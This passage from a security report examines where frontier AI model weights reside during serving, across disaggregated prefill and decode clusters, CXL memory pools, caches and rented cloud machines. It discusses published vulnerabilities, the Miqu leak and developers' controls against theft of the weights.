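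Other efficiency improvements also reduce the number of model copies needed. When vLLM reached 2,200 tokens per second per GPU on a DeepSeek model, its developers pointed out that operators could serve the same demand with fewer replicas. Operators may not end up with fewer copies, though, because they may use the savings to serve more people.

A service that uses several specialised arrangements needs a copy of the model weights for each. To offer all four of the DeepSeek-V4-Pro arrangements in the table at once, an operator would need at least 12 servers and four full copies. LMSYS's engineers also compressed the expert weights to four bits to make room for the KV cache, which let the cache on the two-server decode unit hold 4.47 times as many tokens. Compression also leaves a thief less data to move.

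The number of machines that share a copy of the model often differs between the prefill and decode groups. NVIDIA's *Disaggregated Serving* gives an example that splits the model across more GPUs for decode than for prefill. In DeepSeek's deployments, four prefill servers shared a full copy, while a decode copy was spread across 18 or 40 servers. An intruder would need to control fewer machines to get a full copy from the prefill group, so a defender with limited resources should probably start by protecting that group. This isn't a general rule, since LMSYS used as many servers for prefill as for decode.

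Mixing hardware, as Splitwise did, can also weaken protection. Jain and colleagues point out that confidential computing has to cover every machine that takes part, so using older accelerators without it would leave some machines unprotected.

### Copies that come and go

Demand for an AI service rises and falls during the day, and the balance between prefill and decode shifts with it. NVIDIA's *High Level Architecture* describes a component called the Planner that responds automatically, for example by adding prefill workers when users start sending longer prompts. Each new worker has to load the weights, so software may create a new copy of the model without anyone specifically approving it.

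Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the reprint of DeepSeek's overview, reports that the V3 and R1 services together used 278 servers at peak. The average was lower, at 226.75, because DeepSeek took servers out of service at night. Each full copy of a model occupies a unit of either four or 18 servers, so 278 servers could hold about 15 to 69 copies of V3 or R1, depending on how DeepSeek divided the servers between prefill and decode.

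Automatic scaling makes it harder to know where the weights are. In Dynamo, new workers register with a discovery service, which tells the router that they are available. The operator can also use this service to see which workers are active. When Dynamo removes a worker, the worker finishes its current requests and is no longer listed there. Removal alone does not erase the weights from the server's disk or spare host memory, so the operator has to arrange for their erasure separately, especially if the machine is going to another team or customer.

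Separate groups do reduce some of this turnover. *DualScale* notes that rearranging a serving system is expensive, which limits how often operators do it. If they can add machines to one phase without changing the other, they need fewer disruptive changes.

New workers may also copy their weights from a running worker, since central storage can be slow when many workers start at once. vLLM's *RFork Guide* describes this method for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. A new worker uses a planning service to find a running worker with the same model and layout, called a seed, and copies the weights directly from it. In August 2026, vLLM (2026) described another weight transfer system, this one for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which serving workers generate answers and the training machines repeatedly send those workers updated weights.

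These transfer services copy the weights themselves from one machine's memory to another's, unlike the exchanges between accelerators described in the previous section, which carry inputs and partial results. A seed must make its weights available to the workers that copy them, so the operator must control which machines can join the service and request a copy. Copying from a running worker also bypasses central storage, so the storage system's access logs would not show it. An operator who uses those logs to count copies also needs records from the planning service.

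### Machines with only part of the model

Some designs divide the work further, within each layer of the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has an attention part, which uses the KV cache, and a feed-forward part made of experts, which does not. Attention–FFN (feed-forward network) disaggregation puts these parts on separate machines. For every layer, the attention machines send intermediate results to the expert machines and get the experts' output back.

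Zhu and colleagues, most of whom worked at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, designed MegaScale-Infer in this way. Each of its expert nodes stores one expert, while every attention node stores a copy of the attention weights. For Mixtral 8x22B, one of the models they tested, it is possible to work out roughly how much of the model each node holds. The model has 141 billion parameters and eight experts, and each token uses two experts and about 39 billion parameters. If *E* is the size of one expert across all layers and *A* is everything else, then

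*A* + 8*E* = 141 and *A* + 2*E* = 39.

Subtracting gives 6*E* = 102, so *E* is 17 billion and *A* is 5 billion. An expert node has about 12% of the model and an attention node less than 4%. To assemble a full copy from these nodes, a thief would need data from all eight expert nodes and at least one attention node.

This looks like a real improvement over a design in which every group holds the full model, but several things weaken it. MegaScale-Infer splits the model this way only for decode, and runs prefill on a separate cluster that would normally still have the full model. Its nodes are groups of one to eight GPUs and need not be whole servers. In one experiment, a model with 32 experts ran on eight servers, so at least one server must have held four or more experts. As with the other ways of splitting a model, the same administrators may control all the machines.

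Serving software may split the work between machines without splitting the weights. In July 2026, vLLM (2026) announced an experimental plugin that runs attention and experts as separate services. Its current version has "full weights on both roles", so each service loads the entire model even though it uses only part of it. A later version could load the experts only on the expert machines. Most of the weights would then be on machines with very little contact with the outside world, since the expert machines receive no user requests and have no KV cache. This would help security, but the developers' stated reasons for the split all concern performance.

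It is also unclear how much separating attention from the experts improves performance. Zhu and colleagues reported up to 1.9 times as much output per GPU as the best existing system they tested. vLLM's developers compared their plugin with a modern arrangement that spreads experts over 64 chips. The plugin produced between 10% less and 11% more output per chip, depending on how they divided the chips between attention and experts. They simulated parts of the setup because they didn't have enough machines. *Revealing the Challenges of Attention-FFN Disaggregation for Modern MoE Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Baidu, describes the method's limits compared with ordinary expert parallelism as still underexplored. Developers are unlikely to adopt the method widely for security alone if it makes their services slower.

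*When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) simulates going further by putting attention and experts on separate machines in both prefill and decode. That would remove the full copy from the prefill cluster, provided each machine loaded only the weights it used.

There are other partial exceptions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a third group of machines that only convert images into a form the language model can use, so they should not need the language model's weights. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) describes prefill machines that run a smaller model than the decode machines. Its developers trained the two models together so that the larger one could use the smaller one's KV cache directly. This increased prefill throughput by 5% to 7% and preserved most of the quality. A thief who reached only the prefill machines would get a somewhat weaker but still valuable model.

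### Flaws in the software between the machines

In 2025, vLLM's maintainers fixed a serious flaw in its Mooncake integration. The flaw could let an attacker run code on the server, according to the public vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025). The integration handled incoming messages unsafely over an unsecured network connection. It also accepted connections on all of the server's network interfaces, which made it more likely that an attacker could reach it. Only installations that used the integration were vulnerable, from version 0.6.5 until the fix in version 0.8.5.

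*CVE-2025-32444* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. The score reflects how much damage an attacker could do after reaching the software, and a properly isolated network would have kept most attackers from reaching it. But serving software must be able to read the weights, so anyone who can run code with its permissions may be able to read them too.

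Similar flaws appeared in several other packages. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces them to the same unsafe message handling, which developers had copied between projects, sometimes line for line. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) identifies the original as a flaw in Meta's framework for its Llama models, with a severity of 6.3 or 9.3 depending on the assessment. The flaw was dangerous where the framework left the affected connection open to the network. Meta patched it in October 2024, and the developers of the messaging library involved also addressed the problem.

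Oligo then found the same pattern in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, Modular's Max Server, vLLM and SGLang. One instance in vLLM, recorded in NVD's *CVE-2025-30165*, is the unrepaired flaw that the previous section described in the older engine. Because of this copying, a developer who runs two different packages, perhaps one for prefill and one for decode, may have the same weakness in both.

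These flaws show that this software can expose the machines that hold weights, but no publicly known theft of weights has resulted from them. MITRE's record for the Mooncake flaw lists no exploitation, but that assessment dates from 30 April 2025, the day the flaw became public, so it doesn't cover any later exploitation. A company whose weights were stolen might also not notice, or might prefer not to announce it.

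Installing the fixes is only part of the defence, because much of this software is not designed for hostile networks. The warning in vLLM's security guide about traffic between servers also covers KV cache transfers, and the guide gives a similar warning about PyTorch, the library on which vLLM is built. For the sake of speed, PyTorch's tools for communication between machines have no authorization system, send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere without checking them. Some of these connections may be open on every network interface even when vLLM runs on a single server.

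The guide recommends running vLLM on an isolated network and configuring it with a specific network address instead of relying on the defaults. A firewall should block all incoming connections except those to the port that receives users' requests. Only trusted machines should be able to reach the ports for KV cache transfers and other internal traffic. With automatic scaling, operators have to apply the same rules to every new worker from the moment it starts. The rules offer much less protection against an intruder who already controls one machine on the isolated network.

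## Shared memory pools and stored copies

Most of the servers described so far keep weights and caches in their own memory. Compute Express Link (CXL) is a standard that lets servers attach memory outside their own boards, and several servers can draw on the same pool. Memory makers promote these pools mainly for KV caches, but researchers have also put model weights in them. A pool can reduce the number of stored copies of a model but may let more servers reach each copy.

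### Attaching, pooling and sharing memory

A processor usually reaches its memory through slots on its own circuit board, so the number of slots limits how much memory a server can have. CXL adds memory over the same kind of connection that servers use for graphics cards and fast disks. The processor reads and writes this memory with the same instructions it uses for its own. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with memory reached over a network, where software first has to copy the data into a local buffer.

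In the simplest arrangement, one server uses the whole memory device. *CXL-ClusterSim* (2026) defines two ways to divide a device among several servers: pooling, in which each portion of the memory belongs to at most one server at a time, and sharing, in which several servers can access the same portion at once.

Suppose 16 servers each need the 405 GB version of Llama 3.1. If every server keeps the weights in its own portion of the pool, the pool contains 16 copies, or about 6.5 TB. With sharing, the pool needs one copy, which all 16 servers can read. Each server still loads the weights into its accelerators to run the model, so sharing reduces the number of copies in the pool but not the number in HBM.

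In larger pools, a CXL switch connects the servers to the memory devices, and software called the fabric manager assigns the memory. *DCD* (Su, 2026), a set of proposed changes to Linux, describes how a server can get more memory without restarting. An orchestrator, which plans the cluster's work, instructs the fabric manager to add memory to a server. The fabric manager then instructs the memory device to offer a portion to the server, whose operating system accepts it and makes it available to a program. When the program finishes, the orchestrator can have the portion released and give it to another server.

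CXL 3.0 introduced sharing to the standard, but engineers have also built shared pools from CXL 2.0 hardware. *Beluga* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Alibaba Cloud. CXL 2.0 does not keep different servers' caches consistent, so if one server changes data, another may keep using an old copy unless software prevents it. Kim and colleagues point out that weights largely avoid this problem because the system writes them once and then only reads them.

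### What is on sale and what is a prototype

Companies already use CXL to give individual servers more memory. *Equilibria* (2026) describes the first stages of CXL's deployment in Meta's data centres. Meta uses it to add old memory chips to new servers, according to Mellor's *Panmnesia boosts CXL scale with fabric switching* (2026). The chipmaker Marvell also reports shipping memory expanders to the largest cloud companies.

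Pools that several servers reach through a switch are newer. The first commercial CXL switch came out in 2025, according to Marvell (2026), which has since bought the switch's developer, XConn. In a separate announcement, Marvell (2026) said that this CXL 2.0 switch was in production and that it expected to send customers samples of the successor in the third quarter of 2026. The successor supports CXL 3.x and can connect 16 or 32 processors to as much as 48 TB of shared memory. The Korean chip designer Panmnesia had pre-release chips for a CXL 3.2 switch in June. Its chief executive, Myoungsoo Jung, said that plugging servers directly into memory devices with several connectors had remained the norm because people expected a switch to add too much delay.

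Much of the recent news concerns demonstrations and plans. *XCENA showcases CXL memory solution for SK hynix at OCP Global Summit* (Nam, 2026) reported that the chip designer XCENA and the memory maker SK hynix showed inference servers sharing a KV cache in October 2026. Samsung and AMD presented a pool that assigns memory on demand, which Samsung says cut the wait for the first token by 38% compared with fixed assignment (ServerNews, *Samsung и AMD представили CXL-пул DRAM для ИИ-инференса*, 2026). Marvell and Penguin plan to have samples of a pool with up to 16 TB of ordinary memory in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Marvell and Penguin Plan Shared-Memory Server Samples for 2027*, 2026). The necessary software is also unfinished. Su's changes to Linux were still under review in May 2026, in their tenth version. *Shared CXL memory pools come with steep software tax* (Downing, 2026) reported on a University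 of Texas at Arlington test in which four servers shared a pool and the software overhead was high enough to threaten further growth.

Pooled memory is slower than a server's own memory but far faster than a disk. *A CXL Memory Rack for Multi-Turn LLM Serving* (Jang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives typical access times of 80 to 140 nanoseconds for a server's own memory, 170 to 250 for a CXL device attached to one server, and roughly 750 through XConn's switch. Results vary with hardware and method. *Building A CSFQ-Inspired Transport for Switched CXL Memory Pooling* (2026) reports only 220.5 nanoseconds through a switch, and *CCCL* (2026) reports 3.1 times the delay of local memory.

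Bandwidth matters more for weights. Yang and colleagues read 46.2 GB per second through one adapter. A server that fetched all 405 GB of Llama's weights through that adapter for every token would need almost nine seconds per token. An A100 reads its own HBM more than 40 times as fast. A pool therefore works well for storing weights until a server loads them, but it is too slow to run a whole model from. The same adapter could transfer all of Kimi K3's weights in about 34 seconds, so their size would hardly slow down an unauthorized copy.

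### KV caches, weights or both

Most of these pools are for KV caches, which do not contain the weights. Yang and colleagues put the caches for 50 million tokens in Moonshot's Kimi service at about 20 TB. Their own pool held 8 TB and could connect up to 16 servers. It cut the wait for the first token by 89.6% compared with a pool that servers reached by RDMA. In partner trials that SK hynix presented in November 2026, fetching a cache from remote CXL memory took 15.45 seconds, while recomputing it took 80.76 seconds (EconoTimes' *SK hynix Sees AI Inference Gains From Memory-Pooling Plan* (2026)).

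Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL*, put part of a model's parameters in a pool. Engram, a design from DeepSeek, adds large tables to a model, in which it looks up learned information about short sequences of tokens. Each lookup needs very little data, about 5 KB per token in each of two layers. At 70,000 tokens per second, this comes to

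70,000 × 5 KB × 2 = 0.7 GB per second,

which a CXL link can easily carry. The delay is a tighter constraint. A decode step in their example takes 3.6 milliseconds for 64 layers, or about 56 microseconds per layer. The first lookup is in the second layer, so the data has to arrive within those 56 microseconds. CXL was fast enough in their tests, and throughput was only 0.4% to 1.2% lower than with the tables in local memory. DeepSeek had not released a model with these tables, so Ma and colleagues simulated the extra work on other models. Someone who copied such a pool would get the tables but not the rest of the model.

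Kim and colleagues went further with CAIRN, a system that puts complete models in the pool. It is for "serverless" platforms, which start a model only when someone sends it a request, so that many models can take turns on the same accelerators. The first server to start a model writes the weights to the pool, along with files that speed up later starts. Other servers then copy the weights from the pool straight to their GPUs. For models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, CAIRN cut startup times from 57–85 seconds to 11–21 seconds. Kim and colleagues had no CXL switch, so they imitated a pool with ordinary memory in a single machine. *Equilibria* found that real CXL memory is somewhat slower than such imitations.

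| Study | What is in the pool | Hardware | Capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | KV caches | Commercial CXL 2.0 switch | 8 TB, up to 16 servers | 46.2 GB/s read through one adapter |
| Jang and colleagues | KV caches | Prototype devices combining memory and SSDs | Terabytes | About 30% lower performance than a 1 TB memory pool, with a sixteenth of the memory chips |
| Ma and colleagues | Engram tables | Commercial CXL 2.0 switch | 256 GB, two servers | 0.4% to 1.2% lower throughput than local memory |
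| Kim and colleagues | Complete weights and startup files | Imitation CXL pool | 96 GB, two virtual servers | 22.4 to 22.7 GB/s read by a GPU |

Storing complete weights in a shared CXL pool is therefore still a research idea. But the hardware on sale is already large enough for frontier models, since Alibaba's 8 TB pool could hold five copies of Kimi K3.

### Who can reach the pool

No theft of weights from a CXL pool is publicly known. The risks described here are inferred from how the pools work. These prototypes were built to measure speed and cost.

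In a shared pool, a server may be able to reach more data than it needs. In Alibaba's design, each server can map the entire pool into its own memory, and the software can assign different address ranges to different servers. This division works only if every server's software keeps to its own range. CAIRN's coordinator tells servers where to find each model. CAIRN also has rules on who may write and when others may read, but these rules keep data consistent and do not stop a compromised server from reading other models' weights. In one of Kim and colleagues' simulations, 160 deployed models shared a single pool. If an intruder took over one server in a real system of this kind, all the models in the pool could be at risk, including those the server never runs.

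Giving each server a separate portion of the pool reduces this risk, but the fabric manager then needs strong protection because anyone who controlled it might be able to assign memory containing weights to the wrong server. Security depends on InfiniBand's subnet manager, described earlier, in a similar way. An operator would want to isolate the fabric manager from customers' machines and record every assignment it makes.

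### Encrypting the link and the memory

Pooled data also travels through a cable, and usually a switch, to reach the server. This gives someone inside the building more places to tap the connection. CXL 2.0 introduced Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which encrypts traffic on the link and detects tampering. IDE does not protect data already in the memory device.

The Trusted Execution Environment Security Protocol (TSP) extends confidential computing to memory attached through CXL. *Introducing Compute Express Link (CXL) 3.1* (Das Sharma and Wagh, 2023) lists it among the additions in that version, released in November 2023. According to slides from the CXL Consortium (2025), which writes the standard, TSP builds on IDE. It separates a customer's protected virtual machine from the cloud company's infrastructure, encrypts sensitive data in the memory device as well as in the server, and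 lets the customer verify the configuration.

However, a change notice from the CXL Consortium (2024) limits TSP to memory expanders connected directly to the ports of the server that uses them. The CXL Consortium's *Compliance chapter additions for TSP* (2024), which adds tests for products, also refers to directly attached memory. A pool that many servers reach through a switch, like Alibaba's, falls outside the stated scope. TSP is therefore better suited to the kind of CXL memory that Meta has deployed than to the kind that could hold one copy of a model for a whole rack.

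It is hard to tell from public material which products have these protections. Most existing processors and CXL memory devices support only version 2.0, according to *Aquifer* (2026). They may have IDE but were designed before TSP existed. Marvell's and Panmnesia's newer switches are based on later versions of the standard, but that does not show that they include every security feature or that the operator has turned those features on. A developer that wants to put weights in a pool would have to ask for confirmation that the protections are present and turned on in each processor, switch and memory device.

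### Clearing memory before reassignment

Ordinary server memory loses its contents when the server loses power. A shared pool is in a separate box, so weights can remain there after the server that wrote them has shut down or been reassigned to another customer. CAIRN relies on this to let a server load weights that another server wrote earlier. Su's changes to Linux also let a server recover its existing portions of a pool after a crash or restart. Jang and colleagues built devices that store most of their data on SSDs, which keep it without power. They chose SSDs because 15 TB of ordinary memory would cost about $782,000, compared with roughly $40,000 for their prototype devices.

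The standard has several ways to clear a device. The Linux kernel documentation describes a "sanitize" command that makes all user data permanently unavailable. It works only on hardware that supports it, and the operator has to disable the whole device first, which would interrupt every server using it. Other commands can erase or overwrite a chosen range of memory. Samsung proposed adding these to QEMU, a program that developers use to imitate hardware, in *hw/cxl/cxl-mailbox-utils*.

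CXL 3.1 also has a setting for devices that clear a portion of memory whenever a server releases it. This is probably the most useful option for a pool whose memory often moves between servers. QEMU did not yet use the setting when Ni (2024) discussed it with other Linux developers in *cxl/mem*. In Su's release procedure, Linux waits until no program is using the memory, clears the processor's cached copies and removes the memory from the server's list. These steps don't erase the data in the device, so an operator has to check that the device erases it before another server receives the memory.

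### Copies in host memory and on local disks

Serving platforms also keep copies of weights outside pools to start models faster. As described earlier, Linux may leave recently loaded weights in spare host memory, but Kim and colleagues describe three platforms that store copies on purpose. ServerlessLLM keeps checkpoints in each server's memory and on its disk. DeepServe loads models into host memory if it predicts that users will soon request them, and WarmServe loads predicted models onto idle GPUs. A server may therefore hold a full copy of a model that nobody has asked it to run, so a list of the models in service would understate how many machines need protection.

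Platforms also have an incentive to store more copies, because the model they need is often not in their caches. In a production trace that Kim and colleagues cite, the model was missing from the server's memory in 20% to 46% of ServerlessLLM's loads.

But extra copies may save less time than expected. In Kim and colleagues' tests, loading weights accounted for only 5% to 11% of startup time. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it took 6.9 of 74.3 seconds, while compiling the model's code took 24.4. CAIRN prepares a process on each server in advance, with all the general software loaded but no model weights. This alone shortened startup by 24%. Sharing the compiled code, which is only 34 MB, saved even more time.

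These results come from small models on fast local disks. Kimi K3 would take more than five minutes to load at the 4.9 GB per second that Kim and colleagues' disks achieved, so the operator of a frontier model has a much stronger reason to keep weights close by.

A shared memory pool could replace many of the copies on local disks. With CAIRN, each server needs only 11.5 MB on its disk for the 7-billion-parameter model, instead of a 15.2 GB checkpoint. An operator would have fewer disks to erase when servers change hands, but would have to guard the shared copy against every server connected to it. Whether this is safer depends on how well the operator can restrict access to the pool. If the design lets every server map the whole pool, separate encrypted disks are probably safer for a valuable model.

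### Remnants in accelerator memory

Weights may also remain in an accelerator after a model stops running. Guo and Tomlinson identify this threat in the NIST draft described earlier. They note that operators may divide one accelerator among several customers to use more of its capacity, and that accelerators, their firmware and their drivers often lack sufficient monitoring. The draft cites research on a separate attack that corrupts GPU memory to make models less accurate, but it gives no example of leftover data exposing a model's weights.

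The risk depends on how often accelerators pass from one customer to another. A developer that rents whole servers for months rarely returns them, and can erase them when it does. Serverless platforms reassign accelerators constantly. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, two servers with one GPU each handled 403 requests for five models in an hour, and the system freed a model's GPU as soon as no requests for that model were waiting. If those models had belonged to different customers, the platform would have had to clear a GPU's memory each time the GPU switched to another customer's model.

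## Running models in other companies' data centres

Google serves Gemini mostly from data centres it runs itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity. In November 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion from Microsoft. A developer that rents loads its weights onto machines that another company owns and repairs, so it depends on that company's staff and controls, as well as its own, to protect them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also build models that compete with those of their tenants.

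### Who controls each layer

In a typical rental, as Jain and colleagues describe it, the developer gives up physical control of the hardware. The cloud company decides who enters the building and who replaces failed parts. It maintains the firmware, the low-level software built into servers and their components. It also runs the network switches and usually a hypervisor, the program that divides one server into several virtual machines. The developer still controls the software inside its own virtual machines, including the serving software.

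The table compares this with two other arrangements. In one, a cloud company sells access to the model as part of its own service. In the other, a customer installs the model on its own premises. Contracts differ and companies publish few of them, so the table gives only the usual pattern.

| Layer | Rented cluster | Cloud's own model service | Customer's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Cloud company | Cloud company | Customer |
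| Servers and accelerators | Cloud company | Cloud company | Customer, or a supplier working for it |
| Firmware and management controllers | Cloud company | Cloud company | Whoever administers the machines |
| Hypervisor | Cloud company, if there is one | Cloud company | Whoever administers the machines |
| Network | Cloud company runs the switches; developer sets rules for its own section | Cloud company | Customer |
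| Serving software | Developer | Cloud company, with software from the developer | Model owner supplies it; it runs on site |
| Keys to the stored weights | Developer or cloud company | Depends on their agreement | Depends on the product |

As a tenant, the developer has the most choice over the keys to the encrypted checkpoint. It can leave the key with the cloud company or manage the key itself. A developer that manages its own key can withdraw it to prevent anyone from loading the stored model again. This does not protect replicas that are already running, because their weights are decrypted in HBM. A stricter arrangement, explained in the next section, releases the key only after the hardware provides proof of what software it is running.

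Developers also add their own controls. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) proposed ending employees' permanent access to its weights. They would instead get temporary access after using a hardware security device, giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. The company also planned to audit its cloud settings regularly and plant fake model weights as traps for intruders. By August 2026, its controls included limits on where in the cloud it stores data, hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts, and rules that reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentator's summary of a company document.

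Most of these controls restrict what someone can do with a login. They help against a stolen password or a careless employee, but a technician with physical access to the server may not need a login. Jain and colleagues point out that the developer can't audit the people who operate the infrastructure, or the other customers on it. Anthropic's own report, as summarised by ai.rud.is, says that protecting weights will get harder, partly because the company's computing is spread across providers with uneven security.

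### Models that a cloud company sells itself

Many businesses buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, which are catalogues of models from several developers. The cloud company handles billing and access, and often runs the model too.

According to Amazon's 2025 documentation for Bedrock, its Bedrock team owns and operates a separate deployment account for each model developer in each region. After a developer delivers a model, Amazon copies it into the account, and the developer has no access to the account. Amazon presents this as a protection for customers, since Anthropic can't read the prompts that they send to Claude on Bedrock. But Anthropic also can't read the account's logs, so it presumably depends on Amazon to notice if somebody copies the weights.

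Google Cloud sells Claude as a fully managed service, so customers send requests without managing the machines. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models in a similar way. According to its documentation, Microsoft hosts the models in its own Azure data centres, and the service does not interact with any service that OpenAI operates. In October 2025 the two companies announced that Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including rights to the model weights. Microsoft therefore has less reason to steal the weights than another host would, and OpenAI's larger concern is probably that an outsider could steal them from Microsoft.

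A cloud company that lists a model in its catalogue may not hold the weights. When Claude appeared in Microsoft Foundry in November 2025, according to Anthropic's documentation, the models ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure and Microsoft provided access and billing. That infrastructure may include rented machines, so the description doesn't show whose building the weights were in.

These public statements are mainly about who can read customers' prompts. A model owner would want to know how many of the cloud company's employees could reach the weights, and what would happen if one of them tried, but the general descriptions of the services don't make this clear.

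### Models on a customer's premises

Some customers, such as governments and banks, can't send their data to an outside data centre. In 2025 Google began selling Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs in the customer's building. One variant runs with no connection to Google or the internet.

A remote thief has no network route into or out of a disconnected system. But the weights are in a building that Google does not guard, and Google can't monitor the machines remotely. The customer's staff, or anyone who bribes them, may have months alone with the hardware. Google relies on the confidential computing features of NVIDIA's accelerators to protect the model. NVIDIA promotes these features as a way to keep the customer's prompts private and to stop the customer from reading the model.

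Without such protection, a customer's employee can leak a model, as happened in January 2024. An anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model named "Miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral sold only as an online service. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. The company had built that model on Meta's Llama 2 and distributed it fairly openly to a few customers.

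The employee did not have to break into anything, because Mistral had given the customer the weights. Mistral had put a watermark in the model, a hidden pattern that helps to identify a copy, but a watermark can only help to trace a leak, not prevent it. Size was not much of an obstacle either, because at five bits per weight, 70 billion parameters take up about 44 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Mensch did not demand that the user take the model down and suggested, apparently in good humour, that the user credit Mistral. The damage to Mistral was limited because the model was already old.

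A partner that can only send requests to a model is a much smaller risk. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. According to ai.rud.is, the key let them use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had accessed any weights. Anthropic could cut off the contractors because the model was still on machines it controlled.

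### The three-way trust dilemma

Running a secret model on shared infrastructure creates a conflict between users' privacy, the safety of the owner's weights and the operator's need to keep out malicious code. Guo and Tomlinson call this the "Trust Dilemma".

When a developer runs its model on a rented server, a reasonable precaution by one party can put another at greater risk. For example, a law firm might upload a client's contract to the model. The cloud company could inspect the server's memory for malicious code, but it might then see both the contract and the weights. The developer could log prompts to detect attempts to copy its model through distillation, but the log would contain the contract. The law firm could insist that the developer never see its prompts, as on Bedrock, but the developer would then be less able to detect distillation.

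The dilemma changes when one organisation has two of the roles. When Google serves Gemini from its own data centres, it is both model owner and operator, so it does not have to hide the weights from a separate operator. When a customer runs Gemini in its own building, the customer is both user and operator. This suits the customer very well, but it gives someone outside Google physical control of the weights. In a rented cluster, the model owner, operator and user are all separate.

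Guo and Tomlinson take the idea from an NVIDIA guide to confidential computing, a technology NVIDIA sells as a solution. Their draft also recommends confidential computing, along with continuous identity checks for every user and device, but only as possible measures that operators must balance against performance. The dilemma can sound worse than it is, because contracts and self-interest provide a good deal of protection. A cloud company that copied a tenant's model would face lawsuits, possible criminal charges and the loss of other customers. These deterrents work less well against a dishonest employee or an intruder, who may not care what happens to the cloud company.

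### Containers, virtual machines and dedicated servers

Operators can separate customers' software using containers, virtual machines or dedicated hosts. A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a restricted view of the server. All the containers on a server share one kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel or in the software that sets up containers may let an attacker in one container take control of the others. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who took over one would still have to get past the hypervisor to reach the others. A dedicated host is a server that the operator reserves for one customer.

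Guo and Tomlinson warn of "breakout" attacks, in which someone escapes from a container or virtual machine and reaches the underlying server or another tenant's memory. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to NVIDIA's GPUs, that made such an attack possible. Many cloud services that rent out GPUs use the toolkit. A customer who could run a malicious container on a vulnerable server could gain full control of it, exposing the data and models of any other customers on the same machine.

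The flaw, recorded as CVE-2025-23266, received a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a cluster. For operators who couldn't update at once, NVIDIA published a setting that turned off the vulnerable feature. No theft of weights through this flaw is publicly known. Wiz, which had found another serious escape flaw in the same toolkit a year earlier, advised operators not to rely on containers alone to separate customers, but to add a stronger barrier such as a virtual machine.

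The flaw mattered most to services that place several customers on one server. Frontier models rarely share a server with other customers' code, but the developer might run untrusted code there itself. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI agents often run code in isolated environments called sandboxes. If a developer ran its users' sandboxes on the same servers as its model, code that escaped a sandbox could expose the weights. Putting the sandboxes on separate machines avoids most of this risk at a modest cost.

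A dedicated server isn't shared with other customers, but it still has previous and future tenants. In a "bare-metal" rental, the customer gets the physical machine without a hypervisor and may be able to alter its firmware. Guo and Tomlinson are especially concerned about UEFI, the firmware that starts the operating system. Malicious code there can survive a reinstalled operating system and even a new disk. They say an attacker might get the necessary access by renting the server as a bare-metal customer or by taking over its management controller. A developer that moves onto a dedicated server therefore has to trust that the operator checked the firmware after the last tenant left.

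The management controller described earlier is also a risk while the server is in use. It has its own network, and the developer's security software may not detect what an administrator does through the controller. Guo and Tomlinson cite NVIDIA research that found weaknesses in such controllers, including leaked credentials, insecure remote interfaces and ways to move from the controller to the server. Only the cloud company can fix these weaknesses on rented machines.

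The draft recommends a hardware root of trust, an unchangeable component that checks each piece of software before the server runs it. This can detect altered firmware at startup. Operators can also block customers from reaching the controllers' network. The developer has to trust that the operator has taken these measures, unless the hardware can provide evidence directly to the developer.

### Are a cloud company's employees "insiders"?

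Anthropic's safety policy set off a public argument about how much a developer promises when its weights are on other companies' machines. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, describes AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Later that month, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that Claude Opus 4 would be the first model released under these protections.

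The security part of the standard commits Anthropic to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, "corporate espionage teams" and internal employees, as well as untargeted state hacking. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with state-level resources that can develop new kinds of attack using unknown software flaws.

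A footnote limits Anthropic's promise about employees to strong controls against "basic" insider risk, which comes from insiders without access to systems that process the weights. The standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it. Before May 2025, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change. The weapons scenario involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting around the safeguards) than through theft. It argued that the few employees who might be able to steal the model did not add much to the risk.

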